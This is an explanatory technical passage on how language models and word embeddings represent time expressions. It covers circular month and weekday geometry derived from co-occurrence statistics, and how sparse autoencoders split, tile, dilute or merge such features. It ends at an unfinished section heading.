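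Faster waves are eigenvectors too, so the circle appears in a plot only if the slowest pair has the largest eigenvalue. That depends on how quickly the association between months fades. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially with the gap, as $\exp(-\Delta x/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ sets the rate and one year has length 2. Contributions from neighbouring years add up, since a mention of April near January might refer to the April before or the one after. For many evenly spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles per year is then

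$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2}$$

If $\sigma$ = 0.5, for example, the association falls to 37% of its value over three months. The squared amplitude is then 1/(1 + 2.47) = 0.29 for the yearly wave, 1/(1 + 9.87) = 0.09 for the half-yearly wave and 0.04 for the next one. The exact formula for twelve points gives 0.30 and 0.10 for the first two. By that formula, the yearly pair accounts for 56% of the total spread of the months and the half-yearly pair for 19%.

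A two-dimensional plot shows the two largest components, which form the circle. A third dimension adds part of the half-yearly wave, which raises the circle at two opposite points and lowers it in between. This bends the circle into a saddle shape, which researchers often compare to a Pringle crisp.

### How closely text fits the assumption

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the symmetry on text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. They averaged $M^\star$ over all pairs of months with the same gap, and these averages explained 87% of the variation among individual pairs. The first two eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. Perfect symmetry would make the eigenvalues equal within each of these pairs. The first pair, which corresponds to the yearly cycle, was clearly unequal, but neighbouring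 months still sat a median of 31° apart, close to the 30° of an evenly spaced circle.

The predicted positions matched the actual ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month labels. Both sets of positions come from the same table, so the 0.96 measures how symmetric the counts are and doesn't test the predictions on new text.

"May" fits worst, because a static embedding has only one vector for all uses of a spelling. The word appears 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues kept only uses with numbers or another month's name next to them, about 16% of the total, which raised the similarity from 0.90 to 0.96. Their filter favours uses beside other months, so it could have strengthened the pattern a little by itself. Karkada and colleagues instead left May out when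 they computed the principal components.

Storan and colleagues also generalise the theory. The shifts that move every month forward by the same number of places form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. They prove that for any group of symmetries in the counts, the group determines the embedding's coordinates. Their second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The chords' co-occurrences hardly depend on key, and their vectors form the circle of fifths from music theory. Circles therefore appear wherever the statistics repeat cyclically, not only in calendars.

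### Why years form a curve with ripples

The sequence of years has a first and a last member, so the rows of its table do not wrap around and the proof for circulant matrices does not apply. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an association that fades exponentially as years get further apart. The components are again waves, alternately sine and cosine, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the first component is a sine wave that covers about 73% of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the second is a cosine wave that covers about 1.1 cycles. Plotting these two against each other gives an open loop. Later components are faster and smaller waves, which appear in three-dimensional plots as ripples along the curve.

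The line of years bends because the association between two years weakens as they get further apart, then levels off. If 1750 is almost as weakly associated with 1900 as with 2000, its vector should be almost equally far from both. That is possible on a curve through several dimensions, but not on a straight line.

The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves with a few kinks. The clearest are at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in so many articles that the years around them don't follow the same co-occurrence pattern as other years.

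A linear probe can still read the date from such a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp. Karkada and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced points with wrap-around. There, the sine wave with $n$ cycles accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of the variation in position, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The probe's error is whatever the missing faster waves would have supplied. With $r$ components, the squared error $\varepsilon^2$, as a share of the total variation, satisfies approximately

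$$\varepsilon^2(r) \propto \frac{1}{r}$$

so doubling the number of components halves it.

They tested this on word vectors for years since 1900, repeatedly training a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on 60 others. The training error fell at the predicted rate. Once the probe had 60 components, it could fit its 60 training years perfectly, and the error on the other years rose sharply. Ridge regression removed this peak in the error.

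This theory makes it unsurprising that Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates using probes. But it doesn't fully fit their results, because the names they probed aren't evenly spaced in time. The theory would apply to those names only if their associations also fade steadily with distance in time.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The months can form a circle even without data from sentences such as "open from June to August", in which two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by changing the Wikipedia table. For every pair of months, they replaced $P_{ij}$ with $P_iP_j$, the value for unrelated words, which sets all 144 entries of the month block to zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the full table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors closely matched the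 co-occurrences they had deleted.

Other words had kept the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

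Here $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,\big[1 + \tilde{K}(t_i - t_j)\big]$$

where $\tilde{K}$ depends only on the gap between the two peak times. PMI then depends only on that gap as well. In this model, translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of the hidden variable, and there is no need to assume it for months in particular.

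The model also explains why deleting the month block does so little damage. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion always changes 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. According to the theory, limiting the vectors to 1,000 dimensions makes them keep the patterns that many words share, and these patterns determine where the months lie. Vectors with enough dimensions to capture every detail of the table would also reproduce the zeros.

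In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month block set to zero, and the circle returned. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and the hundred most seasonal words worked much better than words picked at random. The researchers chose the seasonal words by ranking the vocabulary by how strongly each word's vector leaned towards particular months, so the small test shows that such associations are enough to restore the circle. The experiment on the full vocabulary, which involved no such selection, is better evidence that ordinary text contains enough of these associations.

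Both experiments edit a table of counts, not the text, so a sentence that mentions December, January and skiing still contributes to the entries for "ski" with each month. No one trained a language model without sentences that mention two months, so it is unknown how much such a model would rely on seasonal words.

The failure of the number words helps show what "August" represents. In the edited table, August gets its place from summer vocabulary rather than from being month 8. The seasons and the month numbers put the months in the same order, so a plot of the circle can't show which one determines August's place.

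### Circles in small autoencoders

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar result by studying superposition. They cut Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 vocabulary words each chunk contained as a list of ones and zeros. They then trained an autoencoder to compress this list into fewer numbers and reconstruct it, whereas an SAE expands its input. The underlying variables are also known in advance because they are the words themselves.

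Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between directions can help a network when words are correlated, whereas the standard account of superposition treats overlap as noise that the network has to suppress. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of "December" contributes to rebuilding "Christmas", which is likely to be in the same chunk. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged words in this way, placing the months in a circle with seasonal words near their months.

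The circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In an artificial version with twelve cyclically correlated variables, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each its own perpendicular direction. The months in the Wikipedia autoencoder also moved towards perpendicular directions as the autoencoder got larger, sooner than the Roman numerals did. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements that reflect the correlations.

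The two theories differ on whether circles depend on having limited dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle exists even with unlimited dimensions, because the vectors have to reproduce the co-occurrence table. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input, and with enough dimensions it can do this without using any correlations. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, which depends on co-occurrence, and it has to fit a large vocabulary into a much smaller vector. Gemma-2-2B has over a hundred times as many tokens as dimensions, so both theories suggest it should contain some circles.

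### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover only word embeddings. Storan and colleagues say that applying them to a language model's activations "rests on an empirical premise". One reason to expect the results to partly carry over is that language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, a point Karkada and colleagues take from earlier work.

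Karkada and colleagues looked for the predicted shapes in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". Months formed a circle and years formed an open curve. Years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar activations, which the theory does not predict. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so part of what looks like a representation of the year is a representation of its digits.

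Barenholtz tested the overlap between the two kinds of vector more directly, by using static vectors for names to predict Llama-2-7B's activations for the same names and then removing the predictable part from the activations. That part accounted for at most a third of their variance, but without it the $R^2$ for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. So most of the date information that a linear probe can read from the activations is in the part that static vectors can predict.

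Another line of theory concerns the output projection, the last matrix of a language model. It has one row for each token, which is used to score that token as the next one. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) predicts that the inner product of the rows for two weekdays depends only on the number of days between them, modulo 7. For a set with no natural order, such as fork, plate and cup, it predicts that all pairs are about equally similar. The cyclic pattern is therefore expected only for words with a cyclic relation.

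Unlike static vectors, language models can use context to settle which sense of a word is meant. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the bare word "May", its activation stayed out of line with the other months through all the layers. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became rounder. The theory doesn't explain this, because it assigns each word one row in a table. Longer time expressions raise the same difficulty. Karkada and colleagues could treat "January 1" as a single word and recover a loop of 365 dates, but phrases such as "three days before Friday" are too numerous and too rare to have their own rows, so a model has to compute their meaning.

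### What a circle of months is evidence for

A circle of months in a model's activations is not, on its own, evidence that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic, such as moving five steps round from November to reach April. Text statistics are enough to produce the circle, which also appears in a table of word vectors that performs no calculation. A curved line of years or an accurate linear probe for dates is likewise not enough to show that the model calculates with dates.

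One reply is that the circle reflects a real variable behind the text, the time of year. People write about snow in one part of the year and beaches in another, and the vectors capture this pattern well enough that the circle remains even after every direct link between months is deleted. Karkada and colleagues argue that models then use such structure in their computations. Both points are compatible with the objection. The circle shows that the vectors encode the order and spacing of the months because of the statistics of the text. Testing whether a model calculates with this information requires interventions.

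Calculation can also produce a circle without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap round as weekdays do, and arranged the data so that no pair of numbers occurred more than once. The numbers' vectors still contained a circle, because the network used their sines and cosines to add them. Keeping only the directions for these sines and cosines gave 94% accuracy, and removing only those directions reduced accuracy to 3%. Similar circles can therefore have different origins. Language models are trained on both correlated text and calendar questions, so correlation and calculation may both contribute to their circles.

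The theory also explains the numeric component of time expressions much better than the relational one. Its counts ignore word order, so "March" followed by "April" adds to the same entry as "April" followed by "March", and a mirror image of the circle would fit the counts equally well. The counts determine that March and April are neighbours but not which comes first, and "before" and "after" differ in the order they express.

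Karkada and colleagues extend the model to words that have both a season and some two-valued properties, such as singular or plural. If season and properties affect co-occurrence independently, the two kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces. By the same reasoning, text statistics could give the numeric and relational components of a time expression separate directions in a table of word vectors, which does no calculation. Perpendicular directions would then be no better evidence of separate mechanisms than a circle is of arithmetic. But the result depends on independence, and the parts of a time expression are often not independent.

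## How trained dictionaries divide days, months and years among features

A researcher has to choose a concept before fitting a circle or training a probe. SAE training doesn't require this choice, so any weekday or year features in a dictionary don't come from the researcher's labels. But an SAE gives each feature a single direction, and a circle of months takes up at least two dimensions, so any dictionary that reconstructs the months must divide the circle among several features.

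### Searching for circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, carried out the first systematic search for such groups. They needed a criterion, because any two features span a plane, and the plane may contain nothing more than two unrelated variables. They call a set of coordinates $\mathbf{f}$ reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude are in their example:

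$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Or $b$ may be absent on a share $w$ of the inputs, as with a set of on-off variables for breeds of dog:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b)$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and $q$ describes the remaining inputs. Engels and colleagues call the first kind separable and the second a mixture. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close each set comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation leaves between the two parts:

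$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_{\text{rotations}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

Mutual information is the average PMI between values of $a$ and values of $b$, and it is zero if the two are independent. On a circle, the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, however one turns the axes, so $S$ is high. For the mixture index, let $u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$, with $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, be a point's signed distance from a straight line, and let $u_{\text{rms}}$ be the root mean square of $u$ over all points. The index is

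$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},c}\ P\big(|u| < \epsilon\,u_{\text{rms}}\big)$$

$M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band, whose width is a fixed fraction, set by $\epsilon$, of the points' typical distance from its centre line. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, points split equally between two crossing lines score at least 0.5, because a band along either line contains half of them. Points spread evenly around a circle score about 0.22. A promising group has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

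To find candidates, Engels and colleagues reasoned about how an SAE would reconstruct a circle. With two features, both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A larger dictionary should learn many features that point at different parts of the circle, and neighbouring features should have similar directions. When they tested this on artificial data, an SAE with two features activated both on every input, while one with ten spread its directions around the circle and activated only some of them at a time. They note that in such a case there is no natural choice of directions.

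They therefore clustered the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each cluster, they ran the SAE on a large set of activations and set every feature outside the cluster to zero, which left only the cluster's contribution to each activation. They dropped the inputs on which no feature in the cluster was active, then plotted the principal components of the remaining contributions.

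*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* describes sorting about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters and inspecting roughly half of them by hand. Three clusters had a clear calendar order, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. Each formed a circle in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked activation strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone. When all 1,000 clusters were ranked by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$, which combines a separability index $S$ and a mixture index $M_\epsilon$, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two scores moved months down to 105th, so the ranking helps narrow a search but depends on how the scores are combined.

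For Mistral 7B, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 8. They linked each feature to the two with the most similar directions and deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found weekdays and months, but no other clear case. The weekday circle had "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the month circle had "winter" between December and January. One would expect to find seasons among the months if seasonal vocabulary helps to arrange them, as Karkada and colleagues argue it does in word vectors.

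Engels and colleagues could not tell why they found so few groups. The models may contain few of them, the clustering may miss some, or most may have more than two dimensions and be hard to recognise in a plot. Their criteria are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that a model uses the circle.

### Larger dictionaries, finer features

The number of weekday features depends on the size of the dictionary. Researchers have compared SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest has one weekday feature, which is active on all seven names. The largest has ten, of which three are active on every weekday and seven are each active on one. To count as belonging to one day, a feature had to peak on that day's name in each of its 20 strongest examples. In a plot of the feature directions, the smallest SAE's weekday feature lies near the average of the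 single-day features. Months split in a similar way.

Years divide less neatly among features. Only the largest dictionaries have more than a few features for single years, and most year features cover a range of years or a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades. When the researchers computed principal components from the single-year features between 1900 and 2020, the plot separated only a few years of the twenty-first century and none of the twentieth. Adding the features that cover several years made the plot much clearer, with the years running counterclockwise in roughly chronological order. Distance from the centre seems to reflect how precise a feature is, with features for individual recent years furthest out and features for groups of years closer in.

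The researchers then projected features not directly about years onto the same two components. Ordered by angle, a feature for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump. Some positions are wrong or at least odd. For example, "medieval" is near "fascism", while "knight" is much earlier. The researchers suggest that how often these words appeared in books over time may help explain this. If so, a feature's angle may partly reflect when people used a word rather than the period it refers to.

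These examples are weak evidence for a general timeline. The researchers warn that they are hand-picked, since the labelled points are a random sample only of features that a person could assign to a period. The plot also leaves out 99.5% of the dictionary's features. Nobody measured how well the angle predicts dates for features chosen in advance. Text statistics would also produce this order, since politicians' names co-occur with the years in which they were in the news. The direction of the timeline matches no single feature or principal component of the whole dictionary, so finding it requires starting from a group of year features.

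### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, worked out what it would take for an SAE to represent such a circle as one object. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a representation manifold that lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. An SAE captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if it has a set $S$ of at most $k$ features such that

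$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

The same few features have to reconstruct every point, and their activations change smoothly along the curve.

Suppose, for example, that each day of the week has the coordinates $(1, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where the 1 stands for being a day of the week and $\theta$ increases by 51.4° a day from Monday at 0°. This is a slice through the cone that Engels and colleagues found. Three features can reconstruct all seven days if their directions are $(1, 2\cos\varphi, 2\sin\varphi)/\sqrt{5}$ for $\varphi$ = 0°, 120° and 240°. Tuesday has no feature of its own in this dictionary. The three features' activations are 1.21, 1.02 and 0.01 on Tuesday, and 0.58, 1.46 and 0.20 on Wednesday.

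Seven features that each point straight at one day would also reconstruct the week perfectly. On Tuesday, one of them has an activation of 1.41 and the rest are zero. The sparsity penalty increases with total activation, which is 2.24 in the three-feature dictionary and 1.41 in the seven-feature one. No dictionary can reconstruct the vector perfectly with a total below 1.41, because that is the vector's length, and only a feature that points exactly at the vector reaches this minimum. The penalty therefore favors a "Tuesday" feature in an SAE with enough features, even if the model represents the week as one circular variable.

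Bhalla and colleagues call this second solution tiling, because localised features together cover the curve. It takes two forms. In shattering, each feature is active on its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, several overlapping features are active at each point, so no feature has a stretch to itself. The group then has many more features than there are dimensions, but no small set of them reconstructs the curve.

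They also prove that capture will occur under certain conditions, including that a set of $k$ features spans exactly the right space and that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more, which is one third for a circle. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best features, whereas a real SAE computes its activations in one step. The links in the Mistral clusters had cosine similarities of at least 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that dictionary.

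A benchmark with known answers was used to test when capture happens in practice. It contains 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, each placed at random in a space of 128 dimensions. Every data point is the sum of positions on four randomly chosen shapes. SAEs with 512 features were trained on two million such points, with between 3 and 25 features allowed to be active at once. The test then measured how much of each shape could be reconstructed from only the few features whose directions best matched it.

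The score peaked when about four features could be active and fell on either side. With fewer, the SAE split each shape among features it also used for other shapes. With more, many redundant features fired at each point. Four is surprisingly few, because the shapes have one to four dimensions each, and capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active features. The high score at four may partly reflect good feature directions rather than features that fire together. Either way, the best setting depends on how many things are present at once, which nobody knows for a real language model.

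Bhalla and colleagues repeated the measurement on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 features. They tested nine concepts, including weekdays, years, ages and temperatures. Reconstruction improved as they allowed more features and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each concept needs. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts. The result is an average over concepts and types of SAE, so weekdays alone might come closer to clean tiling. When they sampled points from the space around the weekdays and coloured each by its most active feature, different features dominated around different days, with borders that varied by type of SAE.

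The SAEs divided years differently from weekdays. Most learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so are active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Together these features identify a year much as its written digits do, so 1984 is a combination of "ends in 4" and "the 1980s". The prompts ended with the year, which Llama 3 splits into one token for the first three digits and another for the last. The activations therefore came from the final digit's token, and the periodic features may be responding to that token rather than to a position in time.

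Two SAEs trained on the same model can also divide the same concept among their features differently. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the feature directions matched only weakly, but the patterns of activation along a given concept matched well. The layout of the week is thus a more stable finding than any individual weekday feature.

### Finding a group by how its features fire

If features matter only as a group, one needs a way to find the group. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are an unreliable guide, because features that capture a circle may be perpendicular to each other and features that tile neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions. The results of the searches by direction support this argument. The Mistral clusters included weekdays and months but no years. Another clustering method, applied to the second-largest of the GPT-2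 dictionaries for layer 8, recovered the single-year features but neither weekdays nor months.

Bhalla and colleagues look at firing instead. Simple co-firing counts are misleading, since a feature that is active on most tokens co-fires with everything. Two features can also co-fire only because each tends to fire with a third. To remove both effects, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets in a material influence each other. Each feature has a state $s_i$ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern is

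$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general. With all other features held fixed, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ fire together more often than chance, negative if they do so less often, and zero if they are independent. The sign of the couplings within a group indicates how the SAE represents the concept.

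| | Active on "Tuesday" | Size of the group | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | the same few features as on other days, in different proportions | no more than the number of dimensions | mostly positive |
| Shattering | one feature, or very few | larger | mostly negative |
| Dilution | several overlapping features | much larger | mixed |

In the Ising model, a "Tuesday" and a "Wednesday" feature that never fire together have a strong negative coupling, which marks them as alternatives, though they would look unrelated in a list of features that co-fire. The method therefore ignores the coupling's sign when it groups features. It then checks whether each group's activations have only a few main dimensions.

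The researchers tested five measures of how closely features are related, using three features each for weekdays, colours and temperatures. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between directions and ordinary correlation between activations did not separate them. The test was small, with only nine features, chosen because they were known to belong to these concepts, and it gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

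The method also found groups without labels. In one SAE it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues don't report weekdays or years among the groups it recovered. They describe searching a finished dictionary as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the couplings less clear. Features for two different concepts can also have a positive coupling because the concepts often appear together in text.

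### Dictionaries with groups built in

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, make groups part of the SAE. Their design, SASA, gives each unit several directions instead of one. The encoder for group $k$ computes a short list of coordinates, $\mathbf{p}_k = E_k\mathbf{x}$. The SAE keeps the $s$ groups whose lists have the greatest length and adds up their contributions:

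$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{k\ \text{kept}} D_k\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

Coordinates within a group can be negative, and the penalty for using several of them is no greater than for using one, so training does not reward splitting a circle into pieces. Another penalty, on the singular values of $D_kE_k$, discourages unnecessary dimensions in a group.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove why ordinary SAEs split. Suppose activations of length $t$ fill part of a $d$-dimensional space and at most $k < d$ features may be active on each. The number of features needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ is then at least

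$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a plane and one active feature, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes twice as many features. The bound applies to activations that fill a continuous arc, as times of day might. If weekday activations occupy only seven points, seven features reconstruct them exactly and further splitting gains nothing. A second proof generalises the weekday arithmetic above. It shows that under a penalty on total activation, adding a direction lowers the loss even if the existing features already span the space. This proof doesn't cover SAEs that instead limit the number of active features.

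In Mistral 7B, for example, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features from the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained, and 8 groups of their own, all for their response to month names. The 12 features that contributed most to the representation of months carried 28% of the 77 features' activation, whereas the top 2 groups carried 67% of the 8 groups' activation. In one of these groups, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

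The comparison somewhat favors the groups. Each group has 8 directions, so 2 groups contain 16 of 64 directions, compared with 12 of 77 for the SAE. The percentages also sum different quantities, single activations for the SAE and lengths of coordinate vectors for SASA. The older SAE has twice as many directions as SASA and about 285 active features per token, compared with SASA's 80 active coordinates. In the benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, a high limit on active features was enough to cause dilution.

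Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, matching the training data, the number of directions and the number of active coordinates. They chose one SASA group, or up to six ordinary features, that detected a family of words such as weekdays or months. They then trained a classifier to tell from those coordinates which member of the family was present. Over ten families, SASA reached 86.2%, against 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. The limit of six puts a tiled dictionary at a disadvantage, since six features that each respond to one month can't distinguish all twelve. With a limit of 24 directions, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%. SASA's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and written descriptions of its units predicted their activity less accurately.

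Removing the weekday group's directions from Mistral's activation at an earlier weekday name reduced the probability that the model would produce a weekday next from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, the same procedure reduced it from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the second-best group for the same concept had almost no effect. Because the measure adds up the probabilities of all seven weekdays or all twelve months, it shows that the group matters for producing some weekday or month, but not whether position within the group determines which one.

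A learned group also may not correspond to a single concept. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each kind of expression occupies its own region. It could be a group for calendar time, or several concepts that training put together because there was room. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding the right space doesn't by itself provide meaningful coordinates within it.

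### What a "Tuesday" feature can mean

A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" might represent its own on/off variable or one section of a circular variable that covers the whole week. Its firing doesn't show which, because text has only seven weekday names and we would expect one feature for each in either case.

The order of the directions also doesn't show whether the days form one circular feature or seven separate ones. Seven unrelated variables would have no reason to lie in a ring, but correlated variables can form one, as the month names did in the small autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues. The irreducibility tests can't distinguish the two cases either. A narrow band can pass through two corners of a heptagon, so seven equally common points at the corners have a mixture index of about 0.29, close to the 0.22 of a filled circle. Their separability index is also high, because one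 coordinate generally identifies the day and therefore the other coordinate.

Positions between the days are better evidence. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane of the weekdays. The early version of each day was shifted towards the day before, and the late version towards the day after. If the model used seven on-off variables, we would not expect this shift unless "very late on Monday" also partly activated the variable for Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama step by step from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. This result is weaker evidence, because moving gradually between any two activations tends to change the output gradually.

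The case that features are tiles rather than separate variables is stronger for years than for weekdays. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, weekday features split until each of the seven names has its own feature, which is also what we would expect if the weekdays were separate variables. Year features cover overlapping ranges that become narrower as the dictionary grows, so their boundaries depend at least partly on dictionary size.

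If the "Tuesday" feature is a tile, covering only one day of the week, Tuesday's position as day 2 depends on how the feature's direction relates to those for Monday and Wednesday. Suppressing the feature would remove one value of the numeric component and leave the rest of the week intact. A test of whether weekday position is separate from "before" would therefore have to compare the whole weekday group with the relational features. The dictionary searches so far have covered only the numeric side of that comparison, with reported groups for days, months, years and seasons but none for "before", "after" or "ago".

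## When features that fire together are mistaken for parts of a structure

Suppose a dictionary search found a feature for "three" and a feature for "ago", and both were often active on the last token of phrases like "three days ago". The features may fire together only because the words appear together, so it could be a mistake to conclude that the model builds the meaning of the phrase from these two parts. An SAE can also make the opposite error and learn one "three … ago" feature for two variables that the model keeps separate. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from artificial data, where researchers know the underlying variables.

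### Why an SAE may merge "three" and "ago"

Let the vector at the word "ago" contain two variables at strength 1, "three" with direction (1, 0) and "ago" with direction (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each variable reconstructs it exactly with two activations of 1. The penalty on total activation, known as an L1 penalty, charges for 2. A single merged feature with direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The error is zero in both cases, so training favours the merged feature. The same is true for any positive strengths $a$ and $b$, because

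$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2} < a+b$$

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, made this argument about SAEs in general. He pointed out that merging saves nothing if the separate features fire as well, so the encoder has to switch them off. A reply to his post gives weights that do this. Adjusted for directions of length 1, they are

$$f_{\text{three}} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad f_{\text{ago}} = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad f_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

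Only the "three" feature is active on (1, 0), only the "ago" feature on (0, 1), and only the merged feature on (1, 1). The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases. A researcher could not tell from this dictionary that "three … ago" is a combination rather than a separate variable.

A merged feature takes up a place in the dictionary that another variable could have used. Suppose the dictionary has three places, there is a third, rarer variable, also of strength 1, and the penalty's coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.1. Merging lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059 on each token with the pair. Leaving out the rare variable raises the loss by 0.9 on each token where it occurs, because it adds an error of 1 but avoids the 0.1 penalty on its feature. Merging therefore lowers the total loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare variable. Till argues that enlarging the dictionary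 may not make room for every variable, because variables occur together in varying proportions and the SAE may use the extra features for different mixtures of the same two variables.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn combinations of variables instead of the individual variables. They trained a tiny network to store four variables in two dimensions. The variables came in two sets of two, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one from each set. The network stored the members of a set in opposite directions, with one axis for each set. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to combinations such as "green circle". When the two variables in an input always had the same strength, four of five SAEs found none of the true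 variables, and the fifth found one. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge that if every input is a pair, the pairs are arguably the better description of the data, so they also ran a version in which 75% of the inputs contained a single variable. The SAEs found the true variables more often, but still not reliably. Penalising features for having similar directions, as Till had proposed, didn't help. The diagonals are just as perpendicular to each other as the axes are, so perpendicular feature directions don't prove that the features match the model's variables.

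The experiment is an extreme case because it has as many combinations as variables. Ten numbers and four relations would make 14 variables but 40 combinations, most of them rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true variables when each combination is rare enough, though they did not test this. If they are right, merging is a risk mainly for stock phrases such as "two years ago".

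### Too few features, or too few active at once

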